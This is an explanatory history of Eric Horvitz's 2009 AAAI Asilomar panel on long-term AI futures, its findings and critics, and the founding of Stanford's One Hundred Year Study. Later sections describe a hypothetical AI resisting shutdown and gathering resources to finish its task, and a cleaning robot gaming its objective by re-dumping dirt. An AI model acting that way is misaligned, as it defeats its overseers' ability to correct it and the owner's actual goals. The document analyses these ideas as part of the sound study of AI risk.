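# Eric Horvitz's early work on AI futures: the 2009 Asilomar panel and the One Hundred Year Study

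## How the 2009 Asilomar panel was set up and how it worked

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society of AI researchers, asked 25 people to consider how AI might change society in the long run. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, started the group, which was formally called the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Most of its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and its two chairs published an interim report that August. The panel was an early attempt by mainstream AI researchers to respond collectively to the fear that people might one day lose control of intelligent machines. It also led Horvitz to start the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University has hosted since 2014 and which is meant to appoint a panel of experts every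 five years to report on AI and its effects on society.

Horvitz holds a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford. According to his Microsoft biography, he studies how machines can perceive, reason and decide under uncertainty, and how they can share work with people. He was president of AAAI from 2007 to 2009. He later directed Microsoft Research and then became the company's chief scientific officer. He still held that post in June 2026, when *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported his warning that people have a narrowing window in which to understand AI.

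### The ideas the panel had to judge

Four ideas recur in the panel's work, and writers often confuse them. *Loss of control* is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A faulty autopilot that the pilot can switch off would not count. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking.

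The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Suppose people build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence. The argument gives a reason to think that improvement could repeat, but it doesn't establish how quickly the gains would come or whether they would level off, since a series of ever smaller gains would also fit the premises.

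The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word *singularity* for a point at which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily.

A person can accept some of these ideas and reject others. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), his later memo on the purpose of AI100, Horvitz noted that people who feared uncontrollable machines had imagined both a slow, insidious refinement of systems and a rapid climb to a singularity. People could also lose control of something quite unintelligent. Panel members gave The New York Times the example of computer worms that nobody can eradicate (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009).

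### Why Horvitz called the panel

The terms of reference, still on AAAI's website, were broad. The panel was to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, including machines that reach or surpass human ability. It was to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It was also to consider social, economic, legal and ethical questions, likely changes in how people regard and deal with computers, and steps that could be taken in advance, such as guidelines for research and policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The terms mentioned Good, Vinge and the Laws of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's rules of conduct for the robots in his fiction. A report was to cover the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties.

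The panel's charge formally left the answer open, and the pressure for an answer came largely from outside the field. Horvitz told The New York Times that AI researchers would have to make some statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared the appeal of the technologists' ideas to that of the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the world. The best known of these technologists was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that superhuman machines would bring great gains in wealth and lifespan. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same title as signs of the urgency that non-experts felt.

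AI researchers themselves felt little alarm. According to the two chairs, they openly called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing" compared with the hopes of earlier years. The chairs did see companies and agencies putting AI into use faster and society relying more on automation, and they saw that software toolkits were about to give sophisticated methods to developers outside the research community. But these were reasons to study the effects of ordinary applications and had little to do with superintelligence. About five years later, Bart Selman, the Cornell University computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, wrote in a set of lecture slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and that researchers had found them too alarmist. The general feeling was that the field's development needed careful study but no urgent action.

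The panel had to study the long-term future and also answer a public that its members mostly thought was mistaken. Having to answer the public doesn't make their conclusions wrong, but it means they approached the question of control as a claim made by outsiders, at a time when the machines they worked with every day fell short.

### From email to an interim report

The panel's 25 members, including both chairs, worked in three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led one on potentially disruptive advances, with "nature and timing" in its title. David Waltz of Columbia University led the subgroup on ethical and legal challenges. By August 2009 the chairs were describing Tambe's subgroup as one on "shorter-term challenges",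 with no mention of timing. The interim report gives no dates or probabilities for any advance in AI, although the panel had been asked about timing in the second sentence of its terms of reference.

Members discussed their topics by email and telephone for several months and then met at Asilomar at the end of February. AAAI dates the meeting to the weekend of 21–22 February, but the New York Times put it on 25 February, and the committee that oversees the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) described a three-day meeting in its preface to *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). AAAI's dates are probably right, since it organised the event. AAAI names 19 people in a group photograph from the meeting. The six members it doesn't name there include Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who both took leading posts at AI100.

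The meeting was private, and other scientists first heard about it in July, when the panel presented its work at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour session on the afternoon of 15 July, with Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six panel members as speakers. The speakers included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control.

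The interim report followed in August. It is under 2,000 words long, and in it the chairs wrote that the panel had not yet issued its final report. The New York Times had written that a report was expected before the end of the year.

No final report seems to have appeared. When the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim text as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), it kept the sentence about the missing final report. The AI100 committee, of which Horvitz was a member, mentioned only "a short written report" in 2016. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a reference to the newspaper article, but nothing else by the panel. This makes the panel's judgements harder to weigh, because the chairs summarised what members thought "overall" but published no votes, no dissents and hardly any of the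 arguments that led members to their views.

### Who was in the room

Horvitz and Selman described the panel as a group of "thoughtful computer scientists" and leading AI researchers. The list of members fits that description. It includes Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who worked on machine learning and robotics, and Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence later said that Horvitz brought together AI experts "along with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy, and law", but at most a few members came from those other fields. Margaret Boden was a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Edwina Rissland was a computer scientist who studied legal reasoning. The interim report recommended "engaging ethicists, psychologists, and legal scholars" in future work, which also suggests that the panel had few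 of them.

The panel's membership was narrow. Its members knew what AI systems could do in 2009, so outsiders could not easily accuse them of ignorance. But they also shared a stake in the field's reputation, and none of them had become known for arguing that advanced AI would be dangerous.

The panel as a whole was sceptical of a singularity in its published summary, but McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, expected one. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who talked with him that summer, reported in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), that McAllester thought it could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually. McAllester expected computers that converse easily with people to arrive first, followed by a "chain reaction" of self-improving machines.

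### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar already had a place in the history of science. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published an open letter asking researchers to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They worried that the experiments might make harmless laboratory bacteria dangerous. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in science and says that researchers everywhere observed it.

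The scientists then met at Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*) to decide whether to resume. About 150 scientists attended, along with 16 journalists and lawyers who advised on legal and ethical questions. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should go on under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules set a level of physical containment, up to airlocks and protective clothing, and a level of biological containment for each type of experiment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

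Horvitz and Selman joked that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they also acknowledged the symbolism and wanted some of the association with the 1975 meeting. Both meetings were about the social responsibility of scientists, and the chairs hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the earlier one. But they thought the circumstances were otherwise different. The biologists had met during a moratorium and urgently needed to deal with a new power to alter genetic material. AI in 2009 had no moratorium, and the chairs described a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

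Selman later added a practical difference. The DNA experiments posed immediate risks to laboratory workers and the public, and physical containment largely dealt with them. AI had nothing so obvious to contain. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, because those techniques have so many ordinary uses.

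Enforcement was different too. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. AAAI was a membership society with no comparable power over its members, let alone over companies. If the 2009 panel had wanted rules like those of 1976, another body would have had to impose them. Horvitz told The New York Times that some AI research might one day take place in a high-security laboratory, but the interim report doesn't propose this.

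### Findings on the near term

The interim report on long-term control expressed scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The near-term subgroup, which had more definite problems to work on, recommended more research on using AI to protect privacy, for example through methods that let a company personalise a service while learning less about each customer.

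The subgroup also wanted better cooperation between people and machines, with systems that complement people's strengths and control that passes smoothly between the two. Horvitz later gave China Airlines flight 006 as an example of what can go wrong at the handover. In 1985 the autopilot of this Boeing 747 was compensating for a failing engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. To address such problems, the subgroup proposed more transparent systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty.

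The subgroup warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about a person or organisation over a long period, reasons about what it has learned, and then acts in secret, causing the victim great harm. The chairs knew of no case where this had happened, but they urged researchers to start work on defences in computer security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modelling before the first evidence of such crimes appeared. In 2014 Horvitz called this "criminal AI" and imagined malware that moves between a person's devices and runs experiments to improve its own skills.

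In December 2016, Horvitz listed the panel's findings again in a set of slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016). The shorter-term findings included "Be ready for jump in ML [machine learning] competency", a warning that does not appear in the interim report. Someone may well have said it at Asilomar, but Horvitz wrote the slide after machine learning had already made its jump, so it is weak evidence that the panel foresaw one.

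### Findings on ethics and law

The third subgroup looked at systems that might one day make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, in areas such as medical treatment and the targeting of weapons. It asked whether existing law was adequate, and especially who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. Courts often decide such cases by asking what harm a careful person would have anticipated. That test is hard to apply when the maker, the owner and the user all did not expect the machine to act as it did. The subgroup raised this problem but did not propose a rule for it.

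It also discussed machines that look or behave like people, especially ones that seem to care about someone but have no feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated one such system, which asked patients about their symptoms by voice. When a mother described her child's diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician who saw it told Horvitz that it was a great idea and added, "I have no time for that."

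## What the 2009 panel concluded about loss of control, and how that was received

David McAllester's subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control" dealt with the fears that had prompted the panel. Its members read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and looked at attempts to set rules for autonomous systems, some of which amount to a formal version of Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Horvitz and Selman described the results in about a page of the interim report.

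### The long-term findings

The main finding was that members were sceptical overall that there would be an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" or a "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The chairs presented this as a response to popular ideas, with Kurzweil's utopia at one extreme and films about runaway robots at the other. The subgroup thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on such extremes and overlooked the ordinary problems and opportunities of using AI.

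Members nevertheless thought it worthwhile to look for better ways to understand and verify what a complex computer system might do. Verifying a system means showing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within certain limits in every situation it might meet, whereas testing covers only the situations someone thought to try. They wanted fewer unexpected outcomes, which is a sensible goal for any complicated software, intelligent or not.

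"Some panelists" also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its variants, wording that suggests this proposal had less support. The chairs gave no examples, but the variants could differ greatly in how much time people would have to react. A program that improves by rewriting its own code might do so many times a day, while one that needs new chips would have to wait for a factory to make them. The chairs expected technical work on the variants to improve understanding of how likely and how dangerous they were.

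The group suggested telling people and organisations about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining the reasons for the "overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It also wanted to educate outsiders about the good AI could do and turn their attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

### How sure the panel needed to be

Horvitz and Selman did not include the rationale that the group wanted to share. They didn't argue for the low likelihood or put a number on it, so a reader can't tell whether members meant one chance in ten or one in a million.

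The panel's advice to do more research required only that it be unsure of the risk, but its advice to reassure the public about a possible catastrophe required good grounds for thinking the chance was tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that members had put the chance of a large-scale loss of control at 2%. Even that low likelihood would easily justify paying some researchers to study the problem, but it wouldn't justify reassuring the public, since most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing.

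The two pieces of advice don't strictly contradict each other, because an expert can call something unlikely and still want to know more about it. But the proposed outreach did not mention any open questions. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was too early to tell the public with much confidence that one was unlikely.

The chairs also grouped several different ideas together as "radical outcomes". Someone who thinks Kurzweil's predictions are far-fetched has a reason to doubt that a singularity is coming soon, but that is little evidence about whether people could control a very capable machine if they eventually built one. An intelligence explosion is also only one way people might lose control.

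The panel was probably comfortable largely because the field had progressed slowly, which the chairs mentioned elsewhere in the report. That slow progress was decent evidence in 2009 that superintelligence was not close. Members may have had better arguments that the chairs left out of a short summary.

### The newspaper version

Many people first heard of the panel from John Markoff's New York Times article "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which appeared on 25 July 2009, some weeks before the interim report. On that point, the chairs reported that the public was worried but the scientists were fairly comfortable, almost the opposite of the headline.

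The article was more balanced than its headline, judging by the long extracts that a blogger copied into *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009). Markoff wrote that the scientists had paid particular attention to the danger that criminals would exploit AI systems as soon as anyone developed them, and that they had also discussed threats to jobs. He quoted Horvitz on why researchers had to answer fears of superintelligent machines. Tom Mitchell, a member of the panel, said he had arrived "very optimistic about the future of A.I." and had thought that Kurzweil and Bill Joy were far off in their predictions. (Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the prospect of superintelligent machines unnerving.) The meeting made Mitchell want to speak out more, especially about the vast amount of data that others collect about people's private lives.

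Markoff also explained Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, in which the "human era will be ended". The interim report contains nothing so vivid. Markoff later told the blogger that he had learned about Good from an interview with Horvitz, the panel's founder.

Readers formed quite different impressions. Lance Fortnow, in *The Singularity*, complained that the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". The blogger thought the panel had mostly avoided superhuman AI and that the meeting didn't sound "terribly interesting". He changed his mind in August after reading the terms of reference, which were more ambitious than he had gathered from Markoff. New Scientist published its own article on 27 July, which AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists as "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

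### Criticism of the report

An early complaint came from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on building machines that can make moral decisions. Three days after the Times article, they pointed out that nobody from the machine ethics community had been at the meeting (Wallach and Allen (2009), *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

Some online critics, who already thought an intelligence explosion was a serious danger, complained that they could find nothing the panel had published to justify its position. They suspected that eminent scientists had made a snap judgement about a subject outside their work. The shared opinion of two dozen leading researchers is some evidence, and the critics could have asked them for their reasons. But people rightly trust a doctor's prognosis without hearing the argument for it, because doctors have seen many similar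 patients. Nobody in 2009 had comparable experience with superintelligent machines, so the panel's opinion needed more support from published arguments.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected to the panel's reassurance, though he accepted much of the reasoning behind it. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) agreed that intelligent machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans". He expected them to put many people out of work, destabilise financial markets and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. He also thought that if people could buy larger artificial brains, the rich would become more intelligent and then richer still, and no one else could catch up. All this could happen while the machines remained under their owners' control. If Hibbard was right, the panel was wrong to take comfort about radical outcomes in general from a low chance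 of losing control.

*Singularity Hypotheses* printed two short commentaries with Horvitz and Selman's text in 2012. In the critical one, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel wrote that the report reflected the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might come in the not so distant future, probably inspired by neuroscience, and named deep machine learning as one promising approach. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and ask what would follow, for instance how much time people would have before they could no longer control the machines' development. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

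Vinge wrote the other commentary, which was much friendlier, although the panel had doubted his best-known prediction, the singularity. He especially agreed about the importance of better software and hardware for collaboration, and he called this, along with continued discussion, the most important measure for a good outcome. He did not address the panel's scepticism about the singularity or its advice to reassure the public.

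The lack of a published argument seems the most damaging of these criticisms, because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. Arel's criticism depended on whether a breakthrough was coming, and other researchers soon began to think one was.

### A change of mind among researchers

IJCAI, the conference where the panel had presented its work, held a 90-minute discussion in 2013 called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, chaired it. The speakers included Sebastian Thrun, who had been on the 2009 panel, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Bryson, who also spoke, remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial" (*IJCAI 2013 Panel*, 2013).

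In slides from about 2014, Selman wrote that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers" in the five years since the panel. He gave no figures, so this is one well-placed person's impression. He mainly attributed the change to machine perception, which had finally started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had built methods for planning, reasoning and learning that relied on a description of the system's surroundings, which usually nothing could provide. Selman recalled that Stanley, the car that Thrun's team raced across a desert in 2005, had driven "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could connect perception to decades of existing techniques.

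Selman also pointed to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He admitted that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. He mentioned that companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were taking a commercial interest in AI on an unprecedented scale.

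All of these are reasons to expect faster progress. Selman did not say that researchers had found a flaw in an earlier argument that people would stay in control, which is further evidence that the panel's comfort had depended on advanced AI being far away. He still listed important unknowns, including common sense. For example, if a ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", a machine should know that "it" means the table. Language models now answer such questions easily.

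Selman wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that they had no consensus on what to do about it. He favoured safeguards that would keep a system's behaviour within acceptable limits, either through provable constraints or through separate AI modules that monitor the system as it runs. The first approach is close to the verification research the panel had recommended in 2009.

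### The 2015 research priorities

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) developed that recommendation much further in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They called their work a "natural continuation" of the panel and similar projects, and thanked Horvitz, Selman and two other panel members, Tom Dietterich and David Parkes, for their feedback.

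The paper has a more careful account of what verification can achieve. Engineers can prove that a system meets its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible can do best by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct but wouldn't help the owner. Systems that rewrite themselves pose another problem, because under Gödel's incompleteness theorem a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that an equally powerful successor is reliable.

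Russell and colleagues also set out an argument about control that is missing from the interim report. A system that chooses the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. It also has a reason to gather resources, since these help with almost any task. This doesn't require feelings, malice or self-improvement at an accelerating rate. The argument does assume a very capable system that pursues its task single-mindedly, and Russell and colleagues thought researchers might be able to design systems that accept correction. But if the argument is sound, doubts about an intelligence explosion are not enough to show that people will keep control.

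They also argued that a much lower probability was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research: the chance of building AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible". They compared this to buying home insurance even though the house will probably never burn down. By this standard, most of the 2009 panel could have supported the research while remaining sceptical.

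However, the paper makes the panel look less dismissive than it was. It quotes the interim report at length on the intelligence explosion, but uses an ellipsis in place of the words about scepticism towards a singularity and the "large-scale loss of control", and ends the quotation just before the advice to reassure the public.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

The panel members' views later diverged. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, a member who later ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the danger. Etzioni objected to Bostrom's reliance on surveys of AI researchers and offered a survey of his own.

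AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for significant and sustained achievements in AI. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5% of respondents chose either that or "never".

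The survey is reasonable evidence that senior AI researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon, although more than half of the Fellows did not reply. But Etzioni's headline was about whether experts saw a threat, which he had not asked them.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, made this their central objection in a reply titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat. He and Dafoe also pointed out that Bostrom had explicitly declined to argue that a breakthrough was near. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.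 That figure covers any bad outcome, not just loss of control. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That slightly overstates the result in the other direction, because someone can expect an event without thinking it inevitable.

Russell and Etzioni differed little about timing, but they disagreed about whether anyone should spend the coming decades preparing. That autumn, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reported Etzioni's view that AI had a long way to go before people could or should worry about turning the world over to machines. Russell wrote in the same magazine that there were "probably decades" in which to plan.

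When to start preparing for superintelligence depends on how long the preparation takes. If superintelligence is 40 years away and researchers need 10 years to learn how to control it, they can wait, but if they need 40, they should start at once. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made a similar case. It predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that research should still begin because it would take several decades. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive also doesn't establish what it will do. Dafoe and Russell compared it to climate change, whose worst effects are dangerous even if they are more than 25 years away.

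Etzioni's response of 2 November 2016 was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed the agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. But he didn't explain how a question about dates could show what experts thought about danger. He wrote only that he and his critics differed on many details and that "time will tell".

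*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a larger survey, asked researchers about priorities as well as dates. The combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 30 years among Asian respondents and 74 years among North Americans. Yet 48% of all respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less. Many evidently thought that advanced AI was a long way off and that people should work on its risks anyway.

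## How the One Hundred Year Study was founded and what Horvitz asked of it

In his 2014 framing memo on the purpose of AI100, Horvitz wrote that many of the opportunities and concerns from the 2009 panel "would not be easy to address in a single setting". He wanted a programme that would follow AI's effects on people for a hundred years and keep an archive for later researchers to build on.

Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, traced AI100 to the "many positive responses" to the 2009 panel, which encouraged Horvitz. They described the panel as largely a discussion within the field and wrote that he wanted the new project to extend to other disciplines and to society at large. That would correct one weakness of the panel, which had few members from outside computer science.

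### The gift to Stanford

Horvitz expected a university to be the most stable host, and in early 2014 he proposed the study to Stanford, his alma mater. He said he chose Stanford for its long record in AI and its strength in ethics, philosophy, psychology, law, medicine and neuroscience, all of which he thought the study would need. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) reports that he took the idea to the university's president, John Hennessy, whom he knew as a fellow computer scientist. Stanford accepted in June and announced the study in December.

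Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded the One Hundred Year Study (AI100) with a gift, according to domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015). In his 2016 slides, Horvitz described the study as endowed for as long as Stanford exists. A university invests an endowment and spends the returns, so AI100 should not have to find a new sponsor for each report.

People hoped for different things from the study. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist who helped oversee it, said the complexities of AI had led to "uninformed and misguided perceptions" and that the study would give a more accurate picture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was more interested in how people might control a superintelligence. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) pointed out that two of the 18 topics in the framing memo were about this problem,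 but added that nothing had been announced about how soon anyone funded through the programme would work on it.

### How the study works

A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees AI100, and a faculty director at Stanford runs its administration and programmes. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and computer science, was the first director. About every five years the committee recruits a Study Panel and can give it terms of reference. The panel spends about a year assessing how AI is advancing and how it affects people, then publishes a report with recommendations. The committee takes the findings to people and organisations that might use them. In a revised version of the memo, Horvitz added a sentence that lets the committee call special studies between the regular reports.

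Horvitz wanted the public archive to hold the panels' deliberations as well as their reports. The 2009 panel had published almost nothing about how its members reached their views, so this would be an improvement. Stanford keeps the collection, *The One Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, in its digital repository.

The first round was rushed. Grosz and Stone recalled that the committee had expected to spend several years shaping the project and recruiting people from the social sciences and humanities, but within a few months AI was entering daily life and attracting so much attention that the committee shortened the schedule. It assembled a panel of 17, which brainstormed online, drafted much of the report in one day at a conference in February 2016 and published it that September. Grosz and Stone admitted that the haste had left the panel less varied in geography and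 discipline than they wanted. The committee later added more members from the social sciences and humanities.

The committee has a lot of influence because it chooses both the panel and the question. It considered a general survey of AI and a close study of one technology or one area of application, but settled on life in a typical North American city over the next 15 years. A panel with that task had little reason to spend time on superintelligence, which most senior researchers then thought was further off.

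Each panel now answers a fixed list of questions, which AI100 calls standing questions, so that readers can compare the answers over time. The third report, of November 2026, has twelve standing questions and two "deep dives" into particular subjects, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026). Fixed questions suit a hundred-year study because if one panel says that some ability is far off, the next has to return to the subject, and readers can see whether the earlier panel was right.

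Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now administers the study. AI100 also led to the AI Index, which tracks technical progress, the amount of activity in the field and effects on society. The Index published its first report in December 2017 and was designed to be annual because a lot can happen in AI in the five years between Study Panels.

### The people who stayed on

Four of the seven members of the first Standing Committee had been on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Tom Mitchell, Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, and Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who chaired the committee. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, also a 2009 panelist, chaired the first Study Panel, which included three more 2009 panelists, Milind Tambe, Oren Etzioni and David Parkes. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another 2009 panelist, now chairs the Standing Committee.

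This continuity has given AI100 people who remember why it began and can supply knowledge that the archive alone could not. Grosz, Stone and the others had belonged to the 2009 panel and probably knew of disagreements that the interim report played down. They had also seen how the public received the report.

But the same people had taken part in a panel that was not worried about loss of control, and they now helped decide who would examine the subject next. Several researchers did change their minds, but someone who thinks a danger is remote will tend to leave it out of the terms of reference, and may see colleagues who take it seriously as poor candidates for a panel. None of the first committee's members was known mainly for warning about superintelligence. The committee could have reduced this problem by appointing one or two people who were, so that the discussion included their objections.

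Fewer people from the Asilomar panel now serve on AI100's panels. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the 2026 panel, was not at Asilomar. The overlap among AI100's leaders remains considerable. Horvitz, Conitzer and two colleagues wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), which gives ten priorities for AI research and policy, as a founder and leaders of AI100. Three of the four (Horvitz, McIlraith and Stone) had been on the 2009 panel.

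Horvitz funded the study, wrote its founding text and sat on the committee that chose the first panel. 33rd Square's *100-Year Study on Artificial Intelligence Launched* (2014) listed him and Altman as ex officio members, meaning they had seats because of their roles. He was also a senior executive at Microsoft, which had a large commercial interest in how governments and the public regard AI. The first Study Panel included Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher. Horvitz also lists himself as a member of HAI's advisory council.

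The study's design limits Horvitz's power. Because the study is already endowed, he can't threaten to withhold next year's money. Stanford employs the faculty director, and Horvitz has never chaired the Standing Committee. He also presented his topics as suggestions. Grosz nevertheless called the text the "Donors' 'Framing Memo'" in slides for a 2015 talk, which fairly describes where the first agenda came from. None of this shows that Horvitz influenced a panel's findings. The more likely problem is that readers who distrust the industry will discount a reassuring report, even if the panel reached its conclusions honestly.

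### What the framing memo asked about control

The 18 topics include privacy, law, warfare, neuroscience and whether machines could be conscious. MIRI did not name the two that matched its own work, but they were almost certainly "Safety and autonomy" and "Loss of control of AI systems".

Under "Safety and autonomy", Horvitz asked how engineers could specify a range of safe behaviour and verify that a system stays within it. He also asked how they could make a system behave appropriately in situations nobody had foreseen, and whether a system could recognise that it doesn't know enough to act and ask a person for help. He suggested theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as tools, and expected progress on these questions to be relevant to fears about losing control.

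A machine that asks for help is attractive because nobody can list in advance every situation that a car or a surgical robot will meet. The machine has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, though, and it won't ask if it is confidently wrong. It also has to follow the answer it gets. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that a superintelligent machine would, so research on this topic could make ordinary systems much safer without resolving their main concern.

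"Loss of control of AI systems" addresses the fear that a superintelligence could ignore human wishes and threaten humanity, whether it emerged through slow refinement or a rapid rise. Horvitz noted that people had expressed this concern for more than a hundred years, and that scientists as well as novelists had raised it. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, what people could do to make them less likely, and what research would help them understand an intelligence explosion.

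These questions are more open than the 2009 findings. The panel had wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and that scientists were comfortable. In the memo, Horvitz did not say how likely such outcomes were and asked for an investigation first.

He still seems to have expected the investigation to be reassuring. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and he said studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to make them less likely. He did not mention that a study might find the danger real and the available remedies inadequate, in which case people ought to become more anxious.

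Two other topics were partly about people's fear of AI. Under psychology, Horvitz asked why people fear superintelligence and how popular media contribute to that fear. Under communication, he asked whether anxiety about losing control might slow or stop beneficial research. These questions are reasonable to study, but they are about the public, and answering them would not show whether the machines are dangerous.

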